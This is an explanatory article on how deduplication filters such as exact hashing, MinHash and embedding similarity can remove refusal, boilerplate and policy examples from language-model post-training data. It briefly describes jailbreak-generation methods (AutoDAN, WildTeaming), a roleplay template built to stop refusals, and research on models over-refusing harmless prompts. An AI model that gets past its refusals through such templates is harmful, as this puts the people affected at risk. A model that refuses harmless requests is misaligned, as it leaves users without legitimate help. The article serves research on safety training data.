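# How deduplicating post-training data affects refusals, boilerplate and policy text in language models

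## Post-training data and how duplicates are removed

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Later training stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Post-training datasets are much smaller and consist mostly of example conversations, some of which show the assistant refusing.

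Deduplication removes examples that repeat others in a dataset. Developers routinely apply it to web text, and some tools now apply it to post-training data as well. Much safety data is repetitive on purpose. Thousands of examples may decline different requests in nearly the same words, or open with the same instructions. Deduplication may therefore remove a larger share of safety data than of other data, and the trained model may refuse less often, or differently, as a result. No known published experiment has deduplicated a safety dataset and then measured refusals. The evidence for an effect comes from separate findings, most of them in work with other aims.

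The usual reasons for deduplicating are to reduce cost and measure models more accurately. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, compared models trained on web text before and after removing duplicates. The filtered datasets were up to 19% smaller, and models trained on them predicted unseen text no worse and copied training text about a tenth as often. Over 4% of the validation examples in standard datasets also had duplicates in the training data, which made models look better than they were. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cites a reservation from earlier research that a page with many copies on the web tends to be of slightly higher quality. The Olmo developers removed duplicates aggressively and then put back up to seven copies of the best pages. These findings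 all concern pretraining, so applying them to a few million selected conversations is an inference, though a natural one.

### The parts of a training example

A post-training record is usually an ordered list of messages. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports that the instruction data released with Olmo 3 has 2,152,112 records. Each message has the role of system, user, assistant or environment (used for text such as a tool's output).

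An example record opens with a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation that tell the model how to behave, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Keep your answers short." The user message asks the model to research ways to make counterfeit money. The response begins "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. The system prompt is invented, but the request and the substance of the response come from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which analyzes the parts of responses in a safety dataset to find out which ones cause models to refuse harmless questions.

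Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Developers usually count only the response tokens in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss for one record is −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), summed over the response, where x is the system prompt and user message together and y₁ to y_T are the response tokens. The prompt still affects every prediction, but the model isn't directly trained to write it. Some developers count every token instead, so a system prompt that appears in ten thousand records also gives the model ten thousand training examples of writing that prompt.

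Kim and Kim divide a refusal into a refusal statement and a rationale. The statement is a short, formulaic sentence that declines the request ("I'm unable to assist with that request"). The rationale gives the reason, for instance that counterfeiting money is illegal and damages a person's reputation. Most responses in the dataset they studied contained both.

Boilerplate is wording that recurs with little or no change across many examples. It includes refusal statements and disclaimers such as "This is general information, not medical advice." A rationale can also be boilerplate. Kim and Kim wrote a generic version of each rationale, replacing any mention of counterfeiting with "this kind of behavior." The generic version could follow almost any request for help with a crime, while the version that names counterfeiting fits only a few.

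Policy text is the written rules or principles for the model's behaviour that a developer uses in training, such as a constitution or a model specification. An invented example is "The assistant declines to help with forgery and explains why." The same rule may appear in a long policy document, in a system prompt and in many paraphrases written by another model.

### Who writes the responses

How much a developer can deduplicate before training depends on the stage of post-training. In SFT, both prompt and response exist in advance, and a developer may deliberately repeat one without the other. For its reasoning model, *Olmo 3* reused a set of mathematics problems in which each problem appeared 16 times with different worked solutions. A filter that compared only prompts would delete 15 of the 16 solutions to each problem. The choice of comparison key, the part of each example that the filter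 compares, therefore affects what is removed, as does the similarity threshold.

Preference data pair each prompt with two responses and mark one as better. In *Olmo 3*, a strong model wrote the preferred response and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one, for 200,000 prompts. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, so what the model learns depends on how the two differ. Two pairs with the same prompt and preferred refusal can teach different things if one rejected response gives dangerous instructions and the other merely refuses rudely. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for preparing post-training data that takes account of this. Its exact-match filter compares the instruction and output together for SFT records, and also includes both responses in the comparison for preference pairs.

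In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training, and a program or a second model scores them. The developer supplies only prompts, about 100,000 for the Olmo reasoning model. A filter can deduplicate only these prompts before training, because the responses do not exist yet. Pruning the dataset therefore cannot stop a model from writing the same refusal sentence thousands of times during the run and receiving a reward each time. The library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues can compare whole sets of reinforcement-learning responses, but only once someone has generated and stored them.

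### Exact hashing

The simplest filter removes identical copies. A program normalizes the text, for instance by collapsing extra spaces, and computes a hash, a short string of fixed length that for practical purposes is unique to that text. When two records have the same hash, the program keeps only one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Removing identical copies alone cut the web data for *Olmo 3* from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

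Exact hashing doesn't measure how similar two examples are. Changing a single word produces an unrelated hash, so two refusals that differ only in the name of the crime both survive. Lee and colleagues found many such cases on the web, where computer-generated pages were identical except for a date or the names of places, businesses or products. Removing them requires a filter for near-duplicates, which are examples that are not identical but whose measured similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

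### MinHash

The most common filter for near-duplicates, MinHash, estimates how many short sequences two texts share. A program cuts each text into overlapping runs of words or characters. The runs may be five words long, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, chose for a web dataset covering more than a thousand languages, or three characters long, the default in the library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. If A and B are the sets of runs from two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of all distinct runs:

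J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"I can't help with that request" and "I can't help with that question" each contain four three-word runs. They share three of the five distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 3/5 = 0.6. With three-character runs, they share 24 of 33 and J rises to 0.73, because this comparison also counts the letters "quest" that "request" and "question" have in common.

Computing J for every pair is too slow for a large dataset, since a million examples form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash replaces each text with a short signature. The program applies a hash function to every run in the text and keeps only the smallest value, then repeats this with other hash functions, often 112 of them. Among all the distinct runs in two texts, each is equally likely to have the lowest hash value, and the texts have the same minimum exactly when the run with that value occurs in both.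 The probability that their minimums match is therefore the number of shared runs divided by the total number of distinct runs, which is J.

To avoid comparing all the signatures with one another, the program splits each into b bands of r hashes and compares two texts further only if at least one whole band matches. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents an earlier English web dataset, derives the chance of this step by step. Two texts agree on one hash with probability J, and on all r hashes of a band with probability J^r. They fail to match in a given band with probability 1 − J^r and in all b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance that the filter flags the pair is therefore

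1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the setting in that dataset, the chance of a match is about 92% at J = 0.8 and 5% at J = 0.5. The pair of refusals above would have a 21% chance of a match when the filter uses words and 68% when it uses characters. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 (their formula swaps b and r), and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, used 16 bands of 4. The chance of a match at a given J differs greatly among these three settings.

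| Jaccard similarity J | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Some pipelines check the similarity of a flagged pair before treating it as a duplicate. *SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and accepts only those at 0.80 or above, so its loose bands add computation but don't cause extra documents to be removed. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) also requires 0.8 but estimates the similarity from the 112 hashes in the signature. The standard error of this estimate is √(J(1 − J)/112), or about 0.04 near the threshold, so pairs close to the threshold can be misclassified. *Olmo 3* checked exact similarity for web pages but not for scientific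 papers.

Without a check, chance matches matter most for text that resembles many other examples. If a refusal has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of 100 other refusals, then with 14 bands of 8 it will match about five of them on average, although none is a close copy. An unusual example that resembles no others has no comparable risk of a chance match.

### Embedding similarity

MinHash depends on shared wording. "I can't help with that" and "This is not something I am able to assist with" are both refusals, but they have almost no sequences in common. A filter can catch such pairs by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method for doing this at scale.

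Their procedure first runs every example through a pretrained model and stores its embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups of neighbours, 11,000 of them in the experiments on web text. Within each group, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates. Sorting first reduces the number of comparisons from roughly n² to n²/k for n examples and k groups of equal size, but the program never compares similar examples that k-means has put in different groups. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-preparation software lists essentially the same steps.

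Abbas and colleagues used this method to select 80% of a web-text dataset. Small models trained on that subset matched the performance of a model trained on the 96% left by a MinHash filter. At strict thresholds, the method mostly removed templated text in which a name or place had changed. At looser thresholds, it also removed advertisements that promoted the same brand of shoes but shared no template. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) also found dense clusters of templated text in data already filtered with MinHash. Refusals with fixed openings and changing details have much the same structure as these web templates, so an embedding filter should group many of them together. This is an inference from web pages, since neither team examined safety data.

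The threshold for counting two examples as duplicates varies between papers. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on cleaning web data, gives 0.95 as a typical fixed value and proposes weighted voting for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid deleting too much near the boundary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use 0.92 in their example settings for post-training data. Abbas and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the dataset reached the size they wanted. Under that practice, whether two refusals count as duplicates depends partly on how much data the developer wants to discard.

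### Removal of repeated substrings

Unlike the filters described so far, which delete whole examples, a substring filter deletes a repeated passage and leaves the text around it. Lee and colleagues joined all their documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in this list, so one pass through it finds them all. When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the program cut the passage from one of them. *Olmo 3* applied a variant to the web text that remained after exact hashing and MinHash. It marked repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, kept at least one copy of each, and removed 14% of that remaining text.

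Substring removal has a minimum match length, so it leaves short stock phrases in place. In one dataset of single sentences, 90% of the examples had fewer than 50 tokens, and Lee and colleagues note that the filter could not have matched these even if they were identical. A typical refusal statement has about ten tokens, so the filter would miss it too. It would remove a repeated system prompt of several paragraphs or a long policy quotation, but this would leave a damaged conversation in which the assistant follows instructions that are no longer there. This may be why substring removal is used mainly in pretraining. The library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues offers exact, MinHash and embedding filters for post-training data, but no substring filter.

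### Which example survives

After a filter finds matching pairs, the developer still needs a rule for what to keep. Most web pipelines group examples connected by a chain of matches into a cluster and keep one example from each cluster. As *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains, if A matches B and B matches C, all three form a cluster, even though nothing has established that A resembles C. RefinedWeb keeps a random example from each cluster, *SomaliWeb v1* keeps the longest document, Alrashed and Orabona keep the one they processed first, and *Olmo 3* keeps the most recent. Abbas and colleagues tried three ways of choosing and found a negligible difference in accuracy, but they tested this on captioned images, where one copy of a product photograph is about as good as another. Two refusals with different rationales may not be so interchangeable.

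In greedy selection, the developer ranks the examples, usually by a quality score, and the program goes down the list, keeping each example unless it matches one already kept. Every deleted example therefore matches one that was kept, which the cluster rule does not guarantee. In the case of A, B and C, greedy selection keeps both A and C if A ranks first, but only B if B ranks first.

Given the same matching pairs, greedy selection keeps at least as many examples as the cluster rule, because at least one member of every cluster survives. The gap can be wide for material that varies gradually. In a chain of 100 refusals where each matches only its immediate neighbours, the cluster rule keeps one refusal, while greedy selection keeps between 34 and 50, depending on the ranking. Real clusters can be far larger. Lee and colleagues found a cluster of 250,933 documents in a web dataset, although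 most clusters there contained only two.

Both rules discard the number of copies unless the developer records it. Penedo and colleagues saved the size of each cluster and later used it, together with signs of quality, to decide how many times to repeat the surviving document. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists reweighting examples as a deduplication method. Reweighting can also reduce the influence of repeated text without deleting it. A developer who wants a model to see a refusal phrase often, but not a hundred thousand times, could use either technique to set the frequency.

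## When two safety examples count as duplicates

Most safety examples contain some text that recurs across the dataset and some that does not. Whether a filter treats such an example as a duplicate depends on the comparison key and how much of the compared text recurs. For filters based on Jaccard similarity, such as MinHash, this can be calculated with a short formula.

Suppose two examples share s runs (the short sequences of words or characters that MinHash compares), and each has u further runs that the other lacks. Together they contain s + 2u distinct runs, so

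J = s / (s + 2u)

Two examples match when J is at least the threshold t, which requires s ≥ 2tu / (1 − t). So s must be at least 8u at a threshold of 0.8, about 11u at 0.85 and 18u at 0.9. *TuneAhead* (2026), a paper on predicting fine-tuning results before training begins, gives 0.9 as an example threshold for prompt and response joined together.

Changing a single word can lower the similarity of two refusals considerably, because it changes every run that contains the word. With five-word runs, a different word in the middle of a refusal changes five runs, so two refusals that differ only in that word reach a similarity of 0.8 only if they are at least 49 words long. With three-character runs, replacing a seven-letter word changes nine runs, and the refusals need to be only about 83 characters long.

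### The same refusal after different prompts

If the same 40-run refusal follows two different prompts of 15 runs each, a filter that compares whole conversations gets J = 40/(40 + 30) = 0.57 and keeps both examples at a threshold of 0.8. The refusal would need 120 runs for the pair to reach 0.8. With the 40-run refusal, a MinHash filter with 14 bands of 8 hashes and no later check would still flag the pair about 15% of the time. A much lower threshold would also merge the two examples. *Zyda* (2024), which documents a pretraining dataset, reports that most documents matched at 0.8 looked very similar, but that at 0.4 the filter also began to match documents in different formats.

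Refusals in public datasets tend to have even less in common than this example. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) labelled 8,650 refusals from public post-training datasets. The prompts averaged 713 characters and the responses 377. If two examples of average length had identical responses and entirely different prompts, J would be about 0.2. It would be somewhat higher with three-character runs, since any two English texts share some of those. Lengths varied widely, so two examples with short prompts and the same long stock refusal could still match.

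The result changes if the filter compares only responses. The two 40-run refusals are identical, so J = 1 and the filter deletes one of the two records. This also removes that record's prompt, a harmful request that may appear nowhere else in the dataset.

A filter that compares only responses treats two examples as duplicates only when their responses share most of their wording. In the safety dataset that Kim and Kim analyzed, most refusals continue into a rationale. If two responses share a ten-word refusal statement and then give different 40-word rationales, they have 6 five-word runs in common and 40 each of their own. Their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.07, so the filter keeps both. If they also shared the same generic rationale, they would match.

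The number of duplicate responses also depends on which model writes them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified their reasons for refusing. Across all 16 models, 23% of refusals gave no reason. The share was 92% for GPT-4o, and 77% and 68% for two Llama 3.1 models, and all three often used a stock sentence. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. A developer who generates training data with an older model is therefore likely to get many more identical responses than with a newer one. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not deduplicate the responses.

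### A shared system prompt

Long shared instructions can make different conversations look alike. Suppose two conversations open with the same system prompt of 2,000 runs and continue with different exchanges of 200 runs each. Over the whole conversation, J = 2,000/(2,000 + 400) = 0.83. At a threshold of 0.8 they count as duplicates, although the requests and answers differ. With this system prompt, any two unrelated exchanges of up to 250 runs each would match. At a threshold of 0.85 the limit falls to about 176 runs, so the two conversations in the example would not count as duplicates.

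An exchange of 200 runs is realistic, since the average prompt and response in the data of von Recum and colleagues total about 1,090 characters, or roughly 180 words. But the system prompts in those data averaged only 61 characters, and most public instruction datasets had none, so the problem mainly affects datasets that imitate products with long system prompts. Leaving the system prompt out of the comparison key avoids the problem, but the filter may then merge identical exchanges that took place under different system prompts.

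The same arithmetic applies to long templates inside the user's message. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation, describes a circulating family of roleplay prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. Its embeddings grouped two variants of this boilerplate together. If such a template has 400 runs and the harmful requests placed inside it have 15 each, any two of the resulting prompts have a J of 0.93. A filter that compares prompts would keep one and delete the rest, leaving training data that pairs the template with only one kind of harm.

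### Contrast pairs

Some safety examples are similar on purpose. "How do I kill a person?" calls for a refusal, but it differs by only one word from "How do I kill a process?", a harmless question about computers. The test suite in *XSTest* (2023) includes harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. Its unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones, according to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing model safety. Training data can include similar pairs to teach a model which word makes a prompt unsafe.

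The two questions about killing share 15 of their 28 distinct three-character runs, so J is 0.54 and a filter with a threshold of 0.8 keeps both. If each question begins with "Please answer in a few short sentences.", they share 54 of 66 runs and J rises to 0.82, so a filter that compares only prompts deletes one of them. A filter that compares whole examples keeps both, because one response explains how to stop a program and the other is a refusal, and they have almost no text in common. If the two responses contain 500 unshared runs between them, J falls to about 0.1.

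Some developers remove this kind of prompt deliberately. The pipeline in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) compares only the prompts and treats two as duplicates if their embedding similarity is about 0.9 or more. It then removes families of prompts that share an unusually long opening and differ only in a few names or numbers. That makes sense for financial exercises generated from a template, where a new company name adds little. But in safety data, the few words that differ may determine whether the model should answer.

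Deleting either half of a contrast pair removes the evidence for where the boundary between helping and refusing lies. Without the harmless question, every remaining example that begins "How do I kill a" may end in a refusal, and the model may learn to refuse every question that starts that way. Deleting the harmful question instead leaves only examples in which that opening gets a helpful answer.

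Some indirect evidence suggests that the second example matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared the internal activity of three models and found that harmless prompts the models tend to refuse were closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts were. The paper argues from optimization theory that training on similar prompts changes a model in similar directions. If so, training a model to refuse the harmful question also pushes it to refuse the harmless one, unless the data contain another example that counteracts this. The paper did not test removing one example from each pair.

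Even identical prompts can have opposite answers. *RAW* reports a case in which one user sent the same yes-or-no question twice in a month, and the model refused once and answered once. A filter that compares only prompts would keep just one of these records, and its rule for choosing which one would determine whether the model is trained to refuse or comply. There is a good case for removing one, since together they give the model contradictory training. But the developer should choose which one to keep, because a rule such as "keep the first" doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

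### How a template family becomes one cluster

Clustering can delete examples whose similarity to the survivor is well below the threshold. For example, an 84-word refusal template with four blanks, for the crime, the law, the penalty and a safer alternative, contains 80 five-word runs. Changing the word in one blank changes five of those runs, so two versions that differ in one blank have a Jaccard similarity of 75/85 = 0.88 and match at a threshold of 0.8.

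| Blanks that differ | Shared runs | J | Match at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | 70 | 0.78 | No |
| 3 | 65 | 0.68 | No |
| 4 | 60 | 0.60 | No |

If the dataset contains five versions of an example, each with one more blank changed than the last, every version matches the next. A filter that groups connected matches, as Alrashed and Orabona do for web pages, puts all five in one cluster and keeps a single refusal. The first and last versions differ in every blank and would not match if compared directly. Greedy selection starting from the first version would keep the first, third and fifth.

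A larger dataset makes such chains more likely because it contains more of the intermediate versions. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, describe the same problem in a collection of historical newspaper articles, where a single false match can join two largely unrelated groups. To prevent this, they suggest community detection, a family of algorithms that split a network into densely connected parts. A developer could also compare every member of a cluster with the example that will be kept, and restore those below the similarity threshold.

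### Why embeddings follow no such formula

The formula works because Jaccard similarity counts runs, and each run is either shared or not. The similarity of two embeddings has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the number of words the texts share. Changing one word may barely affect an embedding or may move it a long way.

Developers sometimes choose embeddings because they expect them to distinguish between prompts that share a template. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a training dataset for image generators, rejects MinHash because it may remove prompts that have similar phrasing but different meanings, and instead compares prompt embeddings with a threshold of 0.8. For contrast pairs, this helps only if the embeddings reflect the difference that matters for safety.

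Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safe-Embed* with 11 embedding models and the prompts from *XSTest*, adding 50 unsafe prompts of their own so that every safe prompt had a counterpart. They normalized the similarity scores so that 0 is the average for two random prompts and 1 means identical embeddings. Pairs that used different meanings of the same word, such as "kill", averaged 0.42. Pairs that differed in context averaged 0.59. In one of these, both prompts ask for the best way to steal a car, but only the safe one adds "in GTA 4", a video game. Pairs about history averaged 0.64, such as a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and one about why he was right to do so.

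Filters normally use raw similarity, which differs greatly between embedding models. Converted back to that scale, the history pairs average 0.91 with the ST5-Base model and 0.65 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. At a threshold of 0.9, the average history pair would count as a duplicate with ST5-Base but fall far below the threshold with text-embedding-3-large. Even two random prompts have an average similarity of 0.72 in ST5-Base. A threshold copied from another project is therefore meaningful only when used with the same embedding model.

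The most direct measurement of how similar refusals are comes from *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026), a paper on embeddings that represent a model's likely answer to a text. Refusals to different harmful requests were less alike than the requests (average similarity 0.38 versus 0.52) because the refusals named the topic they declined. In a second comparison, which used the method's own embeddings of 520 harmful requests, embeddings of the expected answers were slightly more alike than embeddings of the requests (0.67 versus 0.61).

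All four averages are well below the thresholds of 0.8 to 0.95 that developers use, so an embedding filter may merge fewer refusals than the results for templated web pages would suggest. But the averages don't show how many individual pairs exceed a threshold, and these refusals were specific to their requests, whereas identical stock refusals have a similarity of 1 in any embedding model. Von Recum and colleagues found clusters of very similar examples in their collection, which they gathered by averaging the embeddings of some known refusals, searching for examples with nearby embeddings, and checking the results with a language model. This method relies on refusals being somewhat alike, but it doesn't show that they are similar enough to count as duplicates.

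A similarity threshold needs to be calibrated against human judgment or a comparable standard. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which searched training data for reworded test questions, calls similarity a "useful but imperfect proxy" for having the same meaning. Its analysis of 128,408 pairs puts a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. In the newspaper study, Silcock and colleagues trained an embedding model on pairs labelled by people, who marked separate articles as different even if they contained the same quotation. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human clusters, the model's clusters scored 91.5 and MinHash's scored 73.7. A developer could label safety examples in the same way, marking two requests as different even when the refusals are identical.

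### Lost copies and lost prompts

Removing a safety example when another record has the same prompt and an equivalent answer means the model will see that example less often, but the dataset still covers the same requests. If no other record contains the request, the model must generalize to it from other examples.

The comparison key largely determines which kind of loss occurs. Imagine 1,000 refusals made from 100 distinct harmful prompts. Each prompt appears ten times, five times with one stock refusal and five times with another. Exact matching gives these results:

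| Comparison key | Examples left | Distinct prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 200 | 100 |
| Prompt only | 100 | 100 |
| Response only | 2 | 1 or 2 |

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 safety examples, made up of 100 prompts that each appear with the same two responses, plus 800 exact copies of those pairs. Deduplicating by prompt and response together removes the 800 copies and keeps every prompt with both responses. Deduplicating by prompt alone also keeps every prompt, but with only one of the two responses. Deduplicating by response alone leaves just two examples, so at least 98 of the 100 prompts are lost.

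The number of examples removed is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Repeating or reweighting the remaining examples can make up for lost copies, but it cannot restore a request if deduplication removed every copy of it.

### CuratorKIT's task-dependent keys

In CuratorKIT, the post-training library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the text compared for duplicates depends on the type of data. For SFT data, the exact-match filter includes the prompt, so the same refusal after two different prompts doesn't count as a match. At the MinHash filter's default threshold of 0.85, two conversations with the same refusal match only if the refusal has more than 11 times as many shingles (short, overlapping runs of text) as are unique to each prompt.

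The library has a separate field for context, such as a passage that the instruction refers to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not list this field among those that the exact filter compares for SFT records. If the filter ignores it, two records with the instruction "Answer the question below" and the same stock refusal count as duplicates, even when their context fields contain different questions.

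The library also has an optional diversity gate. This embedding filter compares each new example with those already accepted and rejects it if the similarity exceeds 0.92. Here the keys are different:

| Type of data | Exact-match filter compares | Diversity gate compares |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Instruction and output | Instruction and output |
| Preference pairs | Instruction and both responses | Preferred response |
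| Reinforcement-learning responses | Instruction and all responses | Instruction |

For preference pairs, the gate compares only the preferred responses. If the preferred response to 500 harmful requests is the same sentence, the gate should accept the first pair and discard the other 499, even if their rejected responses differ. This is an inference from the documented design, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report a test on refusals. A developer who uses the gate on safety preferences could avoid the problem by adding the prompt to the key.

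The default embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also ignores any text beyond its input limit. The documentation gives a default limit of 256 word pieces, although the tokenizer allowed 512, as the user luciancap001 noted in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a developer starts every instruction with the same system prompt and it exceeds the limit, all those conversations get the same embedding, whatever the user asks.

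A second embedding filter in the library keeps its index on disk between runs, so it can also reject a new refusal for resembling one accepted months earlier. The library writes every rejected record to a file, along with the reason. A developer can search the accepted data for each rejected prompt to count how many of the removed refusals were copies and how many were the only example of a request.

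## Whether filters remove safety examples more often than others

If a filter removes a tenth of the refusals and a tenth of everything else, the proportions of the dataset stay the same. Safety data lose ground only when their retention rate, the fraction of a category's examples that survives the filter, is lower than that of other data. For the trained model to see a smaller share of safety examples, four premises have to hold:

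- Safety examples are more alike than other examples on the field that the filter compares.
- The developer runs the filter on the safety examples.
- The keep rule does not protect them.
- No later step restores what the filter removed.

Developers rarely publish retention rates by category, so most of the evidence bears on one premise at a time.

### How alike safety examples are

*Intent Laundering* (2026), a critique of the datasets used to test model safety, makes the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. It found that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had far less duplication when cut to the same size. But AdvBench is a test set of prompts, so the result doesn't show how alike training examples or their refusals are.

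Cutting both sets to the same size was necessary because a prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a near match. In a real training mixture the sizes differ, which can reverse the result. If any two examples in a category of n examples match with probability p, each example has about p × n matches. The instruction data for Olmo 3 contain about 110,000 examples from three safety datasets and 311,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers. If a pair of these reasoning problems were about a third as likely to match as a pair of safety examples, both categories would have about the same number of matches per example.

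The way harmful prompts are written also makes a large difference to how many a filter removes. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared programs that generate jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each program, it averaged the embedding similarity among all successful jailbreaks against the open model Vicuna, using test requests for 159 kinds of harm. The average was 0.97 for AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from human-written ones, even though its prompts asked for different harmful things. It was 0.53 for WildTeaming, which combines tactics collected from real conversations. A developer who deduplicated AutoDAN training data by prompt could therefore lose most of it, while the same filter would keep most WildTeaming prompts. This is an inference, since the comparison covered attacks and not training data.

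*WildTeaming at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a training dataset of about 262,000 examples in which refusals repeat by design. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal to each. The researchers then turned these requests into 82,728 jailbreaks and gave each jailbreak the refusal written for the original request. The 132,778 harmful requests therefore have at most 50,050 distinct refusals. The other 128,756 requests are harmless and have separately generated answers.

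A filter that removed exact copies of responses would keep at most 38% of the harmful examples and presumably nearly all of the harmless ones. Harmful examples would fall from 51% of the dataset to 28% or less. If the plain requests came first in the file and the filter kept the first copy of each response, it would delete all 82,728 jailbreaks.

A filter that compares whole examples would probably keep both a jailbreak and its plain version. One jailbreak printed in the paper is about 80 words long. If its plain version has 15 words and both examples end in the same 60-word refusal, their Jaccard similarity, measured on five-word runs, is only 0.37.

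The figures above are calculated from the dataset's design. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports actual counts for a dataset of questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled for safety. Its larger release has 333,963 labelled records but only 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs and 16,851 distinct questions.

| Dataset | Exact match on | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Question and answer | 333,963 | 99,734 | 30% |
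| BeaverTails | Question only | 333,963 | 16,851 | 5% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | Response only | 132,778 | At most 50,050 | At most 38% |

BeaverTails repeats question-answer pairs mostly because each pair received an average of 3.34 labels from different people, and each label is a separate record. Stock refusals explain little of the repetition, and many of the answers are not refusals, since 55% of the records are labeled "unsafe". Removing the extra records does no harm if the developer has already combined the labels. Otherwise, the choice of which record to keep may matter, because the crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe only 82% of the time. Keeping the first record, for example, could preserve the one label that disagreed with the rest.

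No comparable count seems to exist for CoCoNot, a smaller dataset of requests that a model should decline for safety or other reasons.

Ordinary conversations can be repetitive too. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which trained models to search for prompts that produce a given behaviour, used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It deduplicated the opening prompts using MinHash with a threshold of 0.7, and describes this step as important because a small number of users had sent many similar prompts. A filter that compares prompts might therefore remove a larger share of real chat than of a varied safety dataset.

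### Deduplication in Llama 3

Meta described deduplication in post-training for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models released in 2024, in more detail than most later reports do. Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new SFT data in each. For many prompts, the latest model generated 10 to 30 responses, and Meta kept the one scored highest by a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer). Meta then cleaned and pruned the data.

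In one cleaning step, Meta addressed the data's overly apologetic tone by identifying overused boilerplate phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and balancing the proportion of examples that contained them. Because this step selects examples by phrase, it would affect a refusal that opens with an apology but not one that begins "I can't help with that." Meta does not report the proportions before or after.

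Meta then scored each example for quality and difficulty. It selected examples as high quality if the reward model placed them in the top quarter or Llama 3 gave them full marks. For general English, Llama 3 rated accuracy, instruction following and tone. To measure difficulty, Llama 3 tagged the intentions in each prompt, with more intentions counting as more complex, and rated each dialogue on a three-point scale.

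Meta deduplicated the data last. It grouped complete dialogues by their embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model, and ranked the dialogues in each group by quality × difficulty. It then went down each ranking and kept a dialogue only if its similarity to every example "seen so far" was below a threshold.

That wording does not make clear whether the program compared each dialogue only with those it had kept or also with those it had rejected. If templated refusals form a chain in which each matches only its neighbours, ordinary greedy selection, which compares only with kept dialogues, keeps at least a third of them. Comparing with all earlier dialogues can leave as few as one, because each refusal may match the one ranked just above it, even if that one was rejected.

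It is also unclear how many safety examples went through this filter. Meta divides its SFT data, which it calls the "helpfulness" mix, into general English, code, multilingual text, exam-like questions, reasoning and tools, and long documents, with no category for safety. The mix would have included refusals in ordinary conversations, but it may not have included safety examples that were collected separately.

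### What newer pipelines do

The Olmo 3 paper lists no step that searches the post-training data for near-duplicates. The large deduplication numbers it reports all come from pretraining, so they don't indicate how many post-training refusals a similar filter would remove.

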